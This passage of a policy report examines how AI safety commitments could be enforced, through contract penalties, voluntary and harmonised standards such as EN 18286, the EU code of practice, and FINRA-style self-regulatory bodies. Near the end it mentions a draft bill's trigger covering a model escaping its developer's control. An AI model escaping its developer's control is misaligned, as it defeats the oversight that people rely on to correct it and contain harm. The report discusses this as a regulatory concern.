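For decision A, this means showing the developer the test results, hearing its reply and keeping its competitors off the panel. The body can do all of this in a few days if its rules already provide for it. A body that has to invent a procedure after the model has failed will lose time and may give the developer grounds to challenge the order.

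### Decision A in numbers

If the body cannot get an injunction in time to stop the release, the developer's choice depends on what a breach would cost it. Let B be the developer's gain from releasing 30 days early, L the payment the contract sets for a breach, and p the probability that a breach ends in that payment. A risk-neutral company, which cares only about the average result, complies when pL is greater than B.

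Suppose B is $200 million and p is 0.8. L must then exceed $250 million (200 / 0.8). If the contract set L at $240 million, the expected payment would be $192 million, and the developer would gain an expected $8 million by breaking its promise.

Everyone can see a public release, so p is below 1 here mainly for legal reasons. The arbitrators might rule for the developer, the parties might settle for less, or a court might refuse to enforce the payment because it is a penalty.

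English and American courts would approach a $250 million payment differently. Since *Cavendish v Makdessi* (2015), English courts have asked whether the payment is out of all proportion to the innocent party's legitimate interest in having the promise kept. In a parking case decided alongside it, the Supreme Court upheld an £85 charge on a driver who had overstayed a free two-hour limit by 56 minutes. The operator had lost no money, but it had a legitimate interest in freeing up spaces. SAFA could argue that its interest in keeping a dangerous model off the market is much stronger.

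The American test is harder for SAFA to meet. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of US contract law, the sum must be reasonable given the expected or actual loss and the difficulty of proving it. SAFA's own loss from an early release might be some wasted staff time and a damaged reputation, while the victims of a cyberattack would mostly be outside the contract. SAFA would also have based L on the developer's profit in order to deter a breach, which is close to what American courts mean by a penalty. Raising L may not help, because if doubts about the clause cut p to 0.4, L would have to exceed $500 million, which a court would be even less likely to accept.

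Companies sometimes pay sums of this size without going to court. In 2007 Formula One's governing body fined the McLaren team $100 million over confidential Ferrari documents. McLaren did not appeal, but it needed to keep racing in the governing body's championship.

If expulsion is the only sanction, membership must be worth more than B to the developer, which means over $200 million if expulsion is certain and over $250 million if its probability is 0.8. The lower figure is a hundred times the Frontier Model Forum's total dues in its first year. Membership may be worth more to a company than its dues, but a similar body would still have to offer a far larger benefit, such as access to customers who would not otherwise buy.

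A developer can also avoid both the payment and the delay by resigning. Suppose it gives notice on the day it receives the order, its duties end when the notice period ends, and its $200 million gain would build up evenly over the 30 days.

| Notice period | Days of early release after a lawful exit | Gain from leaving |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | $200 million |
| 10 days | 20 | $133 million |
| 20 days | 10 | $67 million |
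| 30 days or more | 0 | None |

L does not appear in the table because a developer that leaves lawfully breaks no promise. With a ten-day notice period, even a billion-dollar penalty would not keep a developer that valued its membership at less than $133 million in the body.

Thirty days' notice is still too short if the developer expects the result. It could resign on the day it submits the model, and if the tests took 30 days, it would no longer be bound when the order arrived. A 60-day notice period would cover both the tests and the delay. The members could also agree that their duties for models already submitted continue after they resign, which would work however long the tests took.

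### What happens when nobody uses the sanctions

The US chemical industry set a membership rule but hardly enforced it. The Chemical Manufacturers Association created Responsible Care in 1989, after the Bhopal disaster and a decade of falling public trust. Every member had to adopt its codes, which covered more than 100 management practices, and the association's stated policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored them. But members assessed their own progress, the codes set no emission targets, and the association had never expelled a member for failing to comply.

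King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They used official reports of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and industry. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members. Members then improved no faster than non-members, and in some analyses more slowly.

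The finding that members did worse is less certain, because it lost statistical significance when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between firms. They also warn that members may have reported their emissions more carefully, and that the codes might have helped in ways that emissions data do not show. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so a member could point to real progress while doing no better than non-members.

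In the terms of decision A, p was close to zero, so the severity of expulsion hardly mattered. King and Lenox note that antitrust rules often limit how far an industry can punish its own members, so the association was not simply timid. They contrast it with the nuclear industry's safety institute, which was backed by a regulator and by pressure from an insurer. By 2002 the chemical industry had tightened its programme, replacing the old codes and adding a mandatory security programme with third-party checks, according to the industry's reply in Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

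Oversight by a public regulator can help members keep their commitments, although threats do not always help. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) studied when US industrial facilities that had committed to policing their own compliance with the Clean Air Act improved their practices and results, using data from 1993 to 2003. Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and if they had committed without an explicit threat of sanctions. Those with poor records were less likely to follow through, so the members that most need a joint body's rules may be the least likely to keep them. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation could not replace traditional enforcement.

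In 2023 and 2024, 16 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as testing models and protecting their weights. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scores each company using public evidence from the companies up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero on it.

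A zero means that the researchers did not find enough public evidence, and a company may have good reasons to keep details of its security private. The scores therefore measure disclosure as much as conduct. The six highest scorers were all members of the Frontier Model Forum, but they were also among the largest companies, so the result does not show that membership improved their behaviour. Nobody had set up a way to monitor the commitments, which Wang and colleagues consider a basic design flaw.

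Later assessments support the same conclusion. At the Seoul summit in 2024, 20 companies promised to publish safety frameworks and, in extreme cases, not to deploy a model if they could not make it safe enough. Eight had still not published a framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, grades companies on their wider safety practices. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic the highest grade and failed xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral.

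A penalty alone would not make the existing promises enforceable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) assessed 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria and found many commitments too vague for an outsider to tell whether the company had kept them. An arbitrator would have the same trouble. SAFA would have to do its planned work on what those promises require in practice before any contract could penalise a breach.

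## How voluntary technical standards gain legal force

An arbitrator would struggle to judge whether a developer had kept a promise to "test for cyber risk". A technical standard can make such a promise checkable by specifying which tasks the model attempts, which tools it may use and how many tasks it can complete before it fails the test. Voluntary standards bodies publish thousands of standards, on subjects from screw threads to software security, and nobody has to follow one unless a contract or a law requires it. The same would be true of SAFA's standards at first.

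### How standards bodies reach agreement

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write AI standards in a joint committee. Their members are national standards bodies, one per country. OpenAI can send experts to help draft standards, but the American national body votes. The committee circulates drafts and answers comments until no important group still has a serious objection, which is roughly what ISO means by consensus. A full draft then needs the support of two-thirds of the participating members that vote, and it fails if more than a quarter of all votes are against it.

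IEEE, a professional association of engineers, develops standards through two processes. In one, experts take part as individuals. In the other, organisations take part and must pay for membership, according to IEEE SA's *The Entity Standards Development Process FAQs*. A draft standard needs 75% approval.

In Europe, most voluntary technical standards come from CEN and its counterpart for electrical technology, CENELEC. Their members are national standards bodies. When CEN or CENELEC adopts a European standard, every member must publish it in its own country and withdraw any conflicting national standard. This duty applies to the members, and companies can still ignore the standard.

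A vote in any of these bodies is a judgement that the text is technically sound. It doesn't commit anyone to follow the text, not even the companies whose engineers helped write it.

Reaching consensus is also slow. CEN and CENELEC were so late with their AI standards that in October 2025 they allowed drafts to skip the final vote if an earlier round of voting and comments, called the enquiry, had gone well. They would leave comments from that round for the next edition. *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) called this "an exceptional and temporary measure".

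### Contracts and public purchasing

The simplest way to make a standard binding is to write it into a contract. A bank that buys an AI service can require the supplier to follow ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard on how an organisation should manage its AI systems. The supplier then owes this duty to the bank but normally to no one else, and the bank can waive it.

Governments use their purchasing power in the same way. US defence contracts require many contractors to follow cybersecurity guidelines from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency whose guidelines do not by themselves bind private companies. Under the False Claims Act, a contractor that knowingly makes a false claim for payment can owe the government three times the government's loss. In 2025 the defence company Raytheon and the firm that had bought its cybersecurity business agreed to pay $8.4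 million to settle allegations that Raytheon had not met such requirements. The same penalties could support Thomas's idea of buying AI only from developers that meet approved standards.

Public buyers in the EU have less freedom, because a tender that names a standard must normally also accept an equivalent. The blog post *from beligian sewers to bulgarian kerbstones*, by the law firm Anthony Collins, describes a roadworks tender in which the Bulgarian municipality of Pleven named standards for kerbstones and cables without adding "or equivalent". The body that handled the project's EU funding reduced the grant, and the municipality challenged the reduction. A European ministry that required SAFA's cyber test would probably have to consider a developer's evidence that a different test was just as good.

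### Standards in statutes and regulations

A legislature or agency can also make a standard compulsory for a whole industry through incorporation by reference, the technique membership agreements use for their rulebooks. For example, a regulation on pressure vessels can name a standard and require manufacturers to follow it.

A contract can incorporate a rulebook "as amended from time to time", but a US federal regulation can incorporate only a particular edition, which the Office of the Federal Register must approve. If the standards body revises its text, the old edition remains the law until the agency amends the regulation. This prevents a private body from changing federal law by itself, which would also raise constitutional questions about delegation. A federal rule for frontier AI could therefore still require a 2026 cyber test in 2029, when every new model might fail it or it might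 no longer measure the abilities that matter.

Some statutes refer to standards more loosely. California's frontier AI law of 2025 requires large developers to publish a safety framework that describes their approach to incorporating national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices", but it doesn't name any standard that they must adopt. A Texas law of the same year gives companies a defence if they discover a violation through an internal review and substantially comply with a recognised framework for managing AI risk, such as the most recent version of NIST's profile for generative AI. A SAFA standard could become relevant under either law even if no legislator had read it, but neither law would make SAFA's instructions legally binding.

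### Standards as evidence of reasonable care

Standards can also matter in court when no contract or statute mentions them. In a negligence case, the court asks what a reasonable person would have done. In *Ward v Ritz Hotel* (1992), a guest fell over a balcony balustrade that was lower than British Standards recommended. The English Court of Appeal found the hotel liable and treated the standards as strong evidence of what safety required, although the hotel had no legal duty to follow them.

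Following industry practice doesn't guarantee a defence, however. In 1928 two tugs without working radios missed weather warnings and lost coal barges in a storm off New Jersey. Their owner argued that few tugs carried radios. A US appeals court still held in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) that the tugs were unseaworthy, because a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A court could likewise hold an AI developer liable even if it met a SAFA standard, if that standard was too weak.

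If a developer released a model that had failed SAFA's test, the victim of a later cyberattack could use the failure as evidence in a lawsuit against the developer. The victim would still have to show that the developer owed them a duty of care and that the release caused the harm. Causation could be hard to show if the attacker had used several tools. The lawsuit would come after the attack, so it could influence a release only if the developer took the threat of damages seriously.

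### How EN 18286 gained legal effect

Under EU law, authorities must presume that a product built to a recognised standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. This is called the presumption of conformity. The first standard to provide it under the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, was EN 18286. It describes a quality management system, meaning the procedures and records a company uses to control its AI systems as it develops and changes them.

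Under Regulation 1025/2012, the European Commission can ask CEN, CENELEC or the telecommunications body ETSI to write a standard in support of EU law. It sent CEN and CENELEC its first request for AI standards in May 2023, while the AI Act was still a proposal. They accepted the request but missed its deadline of 30 April 2025. After the Act became law in 2024, the Commission issued a new request to match the final text.

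A joint technical committee of CEN and CENELEC wrote EN 18286. According to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), the consumer organisation ANEC took part from the start and pressed for clear requirements on consumer protection. CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July 2026. It did not yet carry any presumption of conformity when CEN-CENELEC wrote later that month, in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), that it "changes everything".

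According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, officials check whether a finished standard accurately reflects the AI Act before they cite it in the *Official Journal*, the EU's legal gazette. The journal publishes only the standard's reference, not its text. The Commission cited EN 18286 through Implementing Decision 2026/2274, which took legal effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation. From that date, following the standard had a legal consequence, although its text had not changed since July.

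Article 40 of the AI Act can give voluntary standards legal effect. The law firm Arthur Cox's briefing *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that providers that implement EN 18286 gain a presumption of conformity with Article 17, which requires a quality management system for high-risk AI. If a company that sells software for ranking job applicants follows the standard, an inspector must initially presume that its quality management system complies with Article 17. The company may use its own system instead, but it must then show that the system meets Article 17.

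An authority can use evidence to rebut the presumption that a manufacturer relying on cited standards complies with the law, and the presumption extends only to requirements that the standard covers. The job-ranking company could have a perfect quality system and still break the AI Act's separate rules on data or human oversight. The Commission's description of manufacturers that rely on cited standards as "automatically deemed compliant" is therefore a little too strong. It appears in a reply published by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

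### The cost of late standards

By early December 2026, EN 18286 was the only standard reported as cited under the AI Act. CEN and CENELEC were still working on others, including ones for risk management, cybersecurity and logging. A company preparing for the high-risk rules could therefore rely on a cited standard for only one of its duties and had to work out for itself how to meet the rest.

Companies strongly want these shortcuts. In *European AI Standards*, Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) interviewed 23 European organisations that develop AI and called harmonised standards (those written at the Commission's request) "the cornerstone of efficient EU AI Act compliance". A start-up that cannot afford a team of lawyers may have little practical choice but to follow a voluntary standard, and will struggle if it isn't ready.

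The delay changed the law's timetable. The main high-risk duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but six days earlier an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force. It postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that the amending law's recitals attribute the postponement to late standards and delays in setting up national authorities. As a result, the presumption for EN 18286 took effect more than a year before anyone had to comply with Article 17.

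The Commission first proposed linking the starting date to the availability of standards and other guidance, subject to a final deadline. Under that proposal, a slow standards committee could have delayed the law. Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead, so the duties will apply even if the remaining standards are late. The Commission can also write its own technical rules, called common specifications, if the standards bodies do not produce the standards.

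### Courts and access to standards

Once a standard has legal effects, people affected by it may want a court to interpret it and may want to read it for free. The EU's Court of Justice has ruled on both.

In *James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt* (2016), Ireland's Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice whether it had any power to interpret a European standard for crushed rock, which CEN, a private body, had written at the Commission's request. James Elliott had built a youth centre in Dublin using crushed rock from Irish Asphalt. The rock contained pyrite, a mineral that can swell, and the floors and ceilings cracked. The builder sued for breach of contract, and part of the argument concerned the standard.

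The Court of Justice held that the standard was part of EU law. Although CEN had drafted it, the Commission had started and monitored the process, the law had set the requirements it had to satisfy, and its legal effects depended on the Commission's citation in the *Official Journal*. The Court also held that the presumption of conformity did not settle the contract dispute, and that the Irish court could decide under Irish law whether the rock was good enough to sell.

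National courts can therefore ask the Court of Justice what a cited standard means. Under Regulation 1025/2012, a member state or the European Parliament can formally object to a standard it considers inadequate. The Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation. After the judgment, the Commission checked standards more strictly before citing them, and industry groups complained about the resulting backlog.

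In 2022 the EU Court of Justice considered an EU tobacco law that required laboratories to measure cigarette emissions by ISO methods never published in the *Official Journal*. It held that the methods could bind manufacturers, which could obtain them through national standards bodies, but not the public generally.

Two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org from the United States and Right to Know from Ireland, asked the Commission for free copies of four standards, mostly about toy safety. The Commission refused, saying that disclosure would harm commercial interests protected by copyright. In *Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know v Commission* (2024), the Court of Justice annulled the refusal. It reasoned that cited standards are part of EU law, so people need to be able to find out what they require, and there was an overriding public interest in disclosure.

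The judgment gave people a way to request cited standards from the Commission, but it did not abolish copyright in them or stop standards bodies from selling them. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a catalogue entry, lists EN 18286 as a paid download. In late 2024, ISO and the IEC, whose text appears in many European standards, challenged the Commission's disclosure of standards in the EU's General Court. American courts have also favoured access. In 2023 a federal appeals court held that Public.Resource.Org's non-commercial posting of standards that agencies had incorporated into law was fair use.

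The public can't learn from a free copy of the final text who argued for which clause. On 27 November 2026, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to make the drafting of AI standards more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The Commission can reject her recommendations, but it must respond to them.

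### The EU code of practice

EN 18286 concerns high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring. For the general-purpose models that frontier developers build, the EU has so far relied on a code of practice. The Commission's AI Office invited thirteen independent experts to lead the drafting, and about a thousand participants, including developers, academics and campaigners, commented. The experts published the code in July 2025, after less than a year of work, and the Commission and the member states endorsed it as adequate. Its safety and security chapter covers the most capable models, those the AI Act classes as posing systemic risk.

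Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in full, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A signatory can use the code to show that it meets the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, and the Commission has said it will focus on checking whether signatories keep their commitments. A developer that does not sign has the same legal duties but must prove compliance in another way and can expect more questions from the AI Office.

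Unlike a cited harmonised standard or the Commission's common specifications, the EU GPAI Code of Practice does not create a presumption of conformity, but its commitments can still be demanding in detail. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines one commitment, which concerns who within a company is responsible for managing risk. It applies methods lawyers use to interpret statutes and produces a detailed checklist for assigning four kinds of responsibility.

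The Commission enforces the AI Act, not the code. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A signatory that breaks the code may avoid a fine if it shows that it met the Act's requirements by other means. Meta can be fined for breaching the Act even though it never signed the code. The White House Accord contains comparable promises about testing and oversight, but no American statute gives an agency similar powers to act when a company breaks them.

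### The Appia Foundation

A standard may require a company to manage risk without specifying how an assessor should check that it has done so. On 17 June 2026, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced the Appia Foundation, which is intended to help fill this gap. Its thirteen initial members include OpenAI and Google, two of the three companies planning SAFA. The others include Microsoft, Siemens and Mastercard, as well as an insurer and companies that assess AI systems.

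Appia plans two layers of specifications. One will explain what existing standards and laws require, and the other how to assess whether a system meets those requirements. Clubic's *Comment la fondation Appia (ARM, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft...) compte imposer ses règles* gives the example of a recruitment tool that combines one company's language model, another's adaptation of it, a contractor's software and an employer's settings. Under Appia's plan, each company would show that its part met the relevant criteria, and companies further along the chain could reuse that evidence instead of retesting the underlying model.

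Appia Foundation calls conformity with its specifications "a technical result, not a legal status" and claims no regulatory authority. Whether that result satisfies a legal duty depends on the law that imposes the duty. The foundation has not decided whether to run its own assessment schemes and leaves that choice to its steering committee.

Like OWASP, Appia calls itself a foundation without having that legal form. It belongs to the Joint Development Foundation, a non-profit affiliated with the Linux Foundation. According to the Joint Development Foundation's *FAQ*, each new project becomes a "series" of a Delaware LLC, a compartment that can hold its own assets and make contracts under Delaware law. Companies join the project itself and sign standard agreements that they cannot renegotiate. These agreements are mainly useful for settling who may use the members' patents and copyrights,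 and save a new body much of the legal work that took up the Frontier Model Forum's first year.

Appia's host also offers a route to formal recognition. Since 2020, the Joint Development Foundation has been able to submit specifications to the joint ISO and IEC committee for a vote (Linux Foundation, *Joint Development Foundation Adds a Path for Formal International Standardization*, 2020). A successful vote would make an Appia specification an international standard, but complying with it would still be voluntary. It would become a harmonised standard and carry a presumption of conformity under the AI Act only if a European standards body adopted it under a Commission request and the Commission cited it.

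Clubic objects that Appia's founders are writing rules they will have to follow themselves. Their expertise makes their involvement hard to avoid, but they could favour tests that they already pass and that smaller rivals find expensive, which is one way of abusing standard-setting under competition law. Appia promises public specifications and an advisory board with members from universities, governments and civil society. The board can object to a weak test, but the member companies write the specifications.

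### What a standard could settle in decision A

In decision A, a good standard would help most in settling whether the model failed. Suppose SAFA's evaluation contains 40 hacking tasks, and a model fails if it completes more than ten. SAFA's testers let the model write and run code, and it completes 14. The developer repeats the evaluation with fewer tools and a shorter time limit, and the model completes eight. Without an agreed method, each side can claim that its own result is correct.

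OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists details that evaluators increasingly need to disclose, including the system they tested, its access to tools, the methods they used to bring out its abilities and the resources available to it. A standard could specify all of these in advance, along with the pass mark. An arbitrator could then decide quickly whether a test result was valid.

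The standard could say that a model "shall not be released" for 30 days after a failure, but the developer could ignore the delay unless something else made it binding. If the developer had signed a membership contract that incorporated the standard, SAFA could enforce the delay under that contract. A government customer could refuse to buy the model, but this wouldn't stop its release to anyone else. A US agency could enforce the delay if it had statutory power to regulate releases and had incorporated the standard into a regulation.

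In the EU, the AI Act already lets the Commission evaluate the most capable models, ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine a provider that refuses. SAFA's test result could be useful evidence, but the Commission would have to reach its own decision, and it might not do so within the 30 days.

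## How a statute makes a self-regulatory body's decisions binding

Congress could give a joint body power over developers that its founders cannot give it. It has given similar power over stockbrokers, futures traders, electricity companies and horse racing to self-regulatory organisations (SROs), private bodies that write and enforce rules for their industries under a public agency's supervision. The best-known SRO is FINRA, which regulates broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves. Hassabis modelled his proposal on FINRA.

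### How membership became compulsory

The law did not at first require broker-dealers to join an SRO. The Maloney Act of 1938 amended the Securities Exchange Act so that associations of broker-dealers could register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) registered the next year. Congress let NASD's members give each other trade discounts and refuse them to outsiders. Without those discounts, a firm that stayed out would have trouble making money from new share issues.

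The SEC at first supervised NASD lightly. A new NASD rule took effect after 30 days unless the SEC disapproved it, and the SEC could rewrite rules only on a few matters, such as how the association chose its officers. Congress tightened supervision in 1975, after a wave of brokerage failures and years of criticism of the fixed commissions that stock exchange members charged. Since then, most new rules have needed SEC approval to take effect, and the SEC can add to or delete from a self-regulatory organization's rules on any subject within its remit. In 1983 Congress ended the last convenient way to avoid joining NASD, which was to accept direct regulation by the SEC. NASD became FINRA in 2007, when it merged with the part of the New York Stock Exchange that regulated member firms.

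Membership therefore took 45 years to go from voluntary to compulsory. The lobbyist Joseph Hoefer, in the Washington Examiner opinion piece *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026), takes this as a reason to start an AI body on a voluntary basis and let Congress decide later. Kahn's *A FINRA for AI?* (2026) reports that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio accepts the pragmatic case for starting that way but wants "a clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory system. Bengio seems right to want one, because NASD's voluntary period depended on a commercial privilege that Congress had given its members, and SAFA would have nothing similar to offer.

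### Writing and approving rules

A firm that wants to trade securities with the American public must now register with the SEC and, with narrow exceptions, join FINRA. More than 3,200 firms are members, according to the Washington Examiner.

FINRA's staff draft its rules and its board approves them. The board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry, according to Thomas. FINRA then files the rule with the SEC, which publishes it for comment and must approve it if it is consistent with the Exchange Act. Among other things, the Act bars rules that burden competition unnecessarily. The SEC has 45 days from publication to approve the rule, reject it or open a fuller review, and a difficult case can take up to 240 days. If the SEC misses its final deadline, the rule counts as approved. Some changes, such as new fees, take effect as soon as FINRA files them, but the SEC can suspend them.

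An approved rule binds every member, including firms that opposed it. An "as amended from time to time" clause in a membership contract has a similar effect, but under a statute a firm cannot avoid the rule by declining to sign.

The SEC also supervises how well FINRA enforces its rules, and can censure it, remove its officers or revoke its registration. In 1996 the SEC censured NASD for failing to police dealers on the Nasdaq market, who had kept the gap between buying and selling prices artificially wide. NASD agreed to spend $100 million over five years on better surveillance and enforcement. The SRO had tolerated conduct that enriched its own members until an outside agency with power over it intervened.

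### Examination, discipline and appeal

FINRA examines its members regularly and can demand documents and testimony. Someone who refuses to answer can lose the right to work in the industry. If FINRA's staff find a violation and the firm does not settle, the case goes through four stages:

1. A hearing panel, normally a FINRA hearing officer and two people with industry experience, decides whether the firm broke the rules and sets a sanction.
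2. The firm can appeal to the National Adjudicatory Council, a FINRA committee that includes people from outside the industry.
3. It can then appeal to the SEC, which reviews the case independently and may cancel or reduce the sanction but not increase it.
4. Finally, it can go to a federal appeals court, which accepts the SEC's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them.

The Exchange Act requires FINRA to tell the firm the specific charges, hear its defence and keep a record.

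FINRA spends well over $1 billion a year, mostly from fees on the industry. Its fines totaled just under $90 million in 2023, less than half of the $200 million that the developer in decision A stood to gain from one early release. Its largest fine, $57 million, went to the trading app Robinhood in 2021. Kahn reports that Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, has said some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply.

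FINRA cannot sue to collect an unpaid fine. In *Fiero v. FINRA* (2011), a federal appeals court held that Congress had not given it that power, so a firm that had already left the industry did not have to pay. A firm that wants to stay in business has to pay, because FINRA can expel it for not paying, and the Exchange Act bars expelled firms from most securities trading. If an expelled firm trades anyway, the SEC can take it to court.

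Under the statute, a broker-dealer that leaves FINRA has to give up most of its business, so it gains little by resigning. FINRA can also bring a case against a firm for two years after it leaves.

### Reliability standards for the power grid

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards for the electricity grid. For decades these were voluntary. In August 2003 a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, and in 2005 Congress passed a law providing for mandatory standards. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) chose NERC to write them, and they became enforceable in 2007.

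A federal statute requires every owner, operator and user of the main US power grid to follow NERC's standards, but does not require them to join NERC.

FERC has less control over rules than the SEC does. It can order NERC to propose a standard on a particular matter, and it can approve the result or send it back, but it cannot write the standard itself. After gunmen shot at a California substation in 2013, FERC ordered NERC in March 2014 to propose a physical security standard within 90 days. NERC met the deadline, and FERC approved the standard in November. FERC thought the word "widespread" made the standard too narrow, but it could not delete the word itself, so it ordered NERC to propose a version without it.

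This arrangement protects technical rules from an agency that understands them less well than the industry does. But it leaves the agency with few options if the SRO stalls, and Thomas notes that FERC cannot impose consequences for an inadequate response. He would let an AI supervisor ask the SRO for a rule by a deadline and write its own if the response was inadequate, which should encourage the industry to write a serious rule first.

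NERC can fine a company after a hearing, and FERC can review the fine or penalise the company directly. A fine cannot take effect until the 31st day after NERC files it with FERC. This is a modest safeguard for a power company, but a 30-day delay would make a similar rule for AI ineffective.

### SRO designs for AI

Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), the white paper behind Walker's June proposal, calls its SRO a frontier AI regulatory organisation (FARO). A company would become a member by developing a frontier model. At first, a frontier model could be defined as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, until the FARO or NIST devised a test based on what models can do. The board would include both independent directors and industry representatives, and the Commerce, Treasury or Energy Department could supervise the FARO.

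The FARO would begin with procedural requirements and add audits against common technical standards later. Each developer would publish its own safety framework, hire an auditor once a year to check its compliance, and attest to the FARO before a major release that it had followed the framework. Developers could respond to an auditor's findings before the report became final, and the FARO would keep the report confidential.

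Google loosely compares the FARO to bodies that enforce binding rules on their members. Its examples include the American Medical Association, which doctors need not join and which cannot revoke their licences. The white paper also proposes that the FARO verify safety practices before a launch, but does not explain how it could stop one. A false attestation might be fraud, but after an honest one the developer would still decide whether to release, until somebody gave the FARO further powers.

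The Treasury plan that Scott Bessent helped develop would put the new body under the SEC. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's report, says it was unclear how the body would be funded, what tests it would run and what the SEC would do. FERC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which supervises an SRO for the futures industry, also have explicit statutory authority over SROs, though Kahn says the SEC is the only federal agency that does. The SEC's experience would not solve the legal problem, because the Exchange Act lets it register associations of broker-dealers, and OpenAI is not a broker-dealer. Thomas adds that the SEC lacks the technical knowledge and the arrangements for handling classified information that the work would require.

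Thomas's own design is the most complete. Any company with a model trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations would have to join, and the supervisor would control that threshold so existing members could not set it to suit themselves. He would build the supervisor from the part of CAISI that tests models before release. It would stay in the Commerce Department but be separate from NIST, which is not a regulator. Foreign developers would have to follow the rules but would have no vote.

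Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three. The members would elect the industry governors together, because a guaranteed seat for each company would make the board too large and give each company a representative to defend its own interests. A new independent governor would need majority support from both groups. This should keep out people the industry considers incompetent or the independents consider captured, though it could also leave seats empty if the groups could not agree.

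Technical staff would draft the rules, and a separate enforcement staff would test models and audit developers from data selection to monitoring after release. The SRO would impose lighter sanctions, such as extra tests, and leave large fines and the suspension of released models to the supervisor. A levy on companies that sell computing power would fund the SRO, and those companies would pass the cost on to their customers. A developer could not then threaten the SRO's budget by withholding dues, as it could in a body like the Frontier Model Forum.

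### Designs that use an agency

OpenAI and Anthropic proposed public agencies in June. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would make CAISI a permanent institution and, once it had enough staff and equipment, require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend changes to a model but could not block its release. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed its statutory deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

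Developers would have to submit to evaluation but would not be bound by the result. The deadline also weakens an understaffed evaluator's position, since a developer whose model was likely to fail would benefit from every delay at CAISI. OpenAI's reason for the deadline is fair, because without one a shortage of government computers could keep a harmless model off the market for months.

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) goes further and offers legislators a range of options. An agency could act if a developer had not published the required reports, if the independent evaluator was unqualified or had too little access, or if a risk assessment found a significant risk of catastrophic harm despite the safeguards. The agency could fine the developer, prohibit it from releasing further models until it fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. To prevent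 abuse, Congress could bar the agency from relying on its own view of the risk and require it to ask a court for any remedy.

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted an agency with the power to block a release "from Day 1". The framework more tentatively suggests that legislators could start with lighter enforcement. The company's later draft bill is narrower still. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), only the Commerce Department could act, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. The model would have to pose a foreseeable, near-term risk of damage above $1 billion or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, and that risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control.

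### SRO or agency

The usual objection to an SRO is that the companies it regulates fund it and help run it. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused FINRA of favouring brokerages over investors. Kahn reports that in the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted", it applied the label to none, although a consultancy that advises in securities lawsuits counted at least 13 that deserved it. Nguyen and colleagues compare an industry-funded evaluator to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 crisis, which charged the companies they rated. They would let developers fund shared testing equipment but never the work of defining what "safe" means. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, Steele (2026) concludes that SROs can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight.

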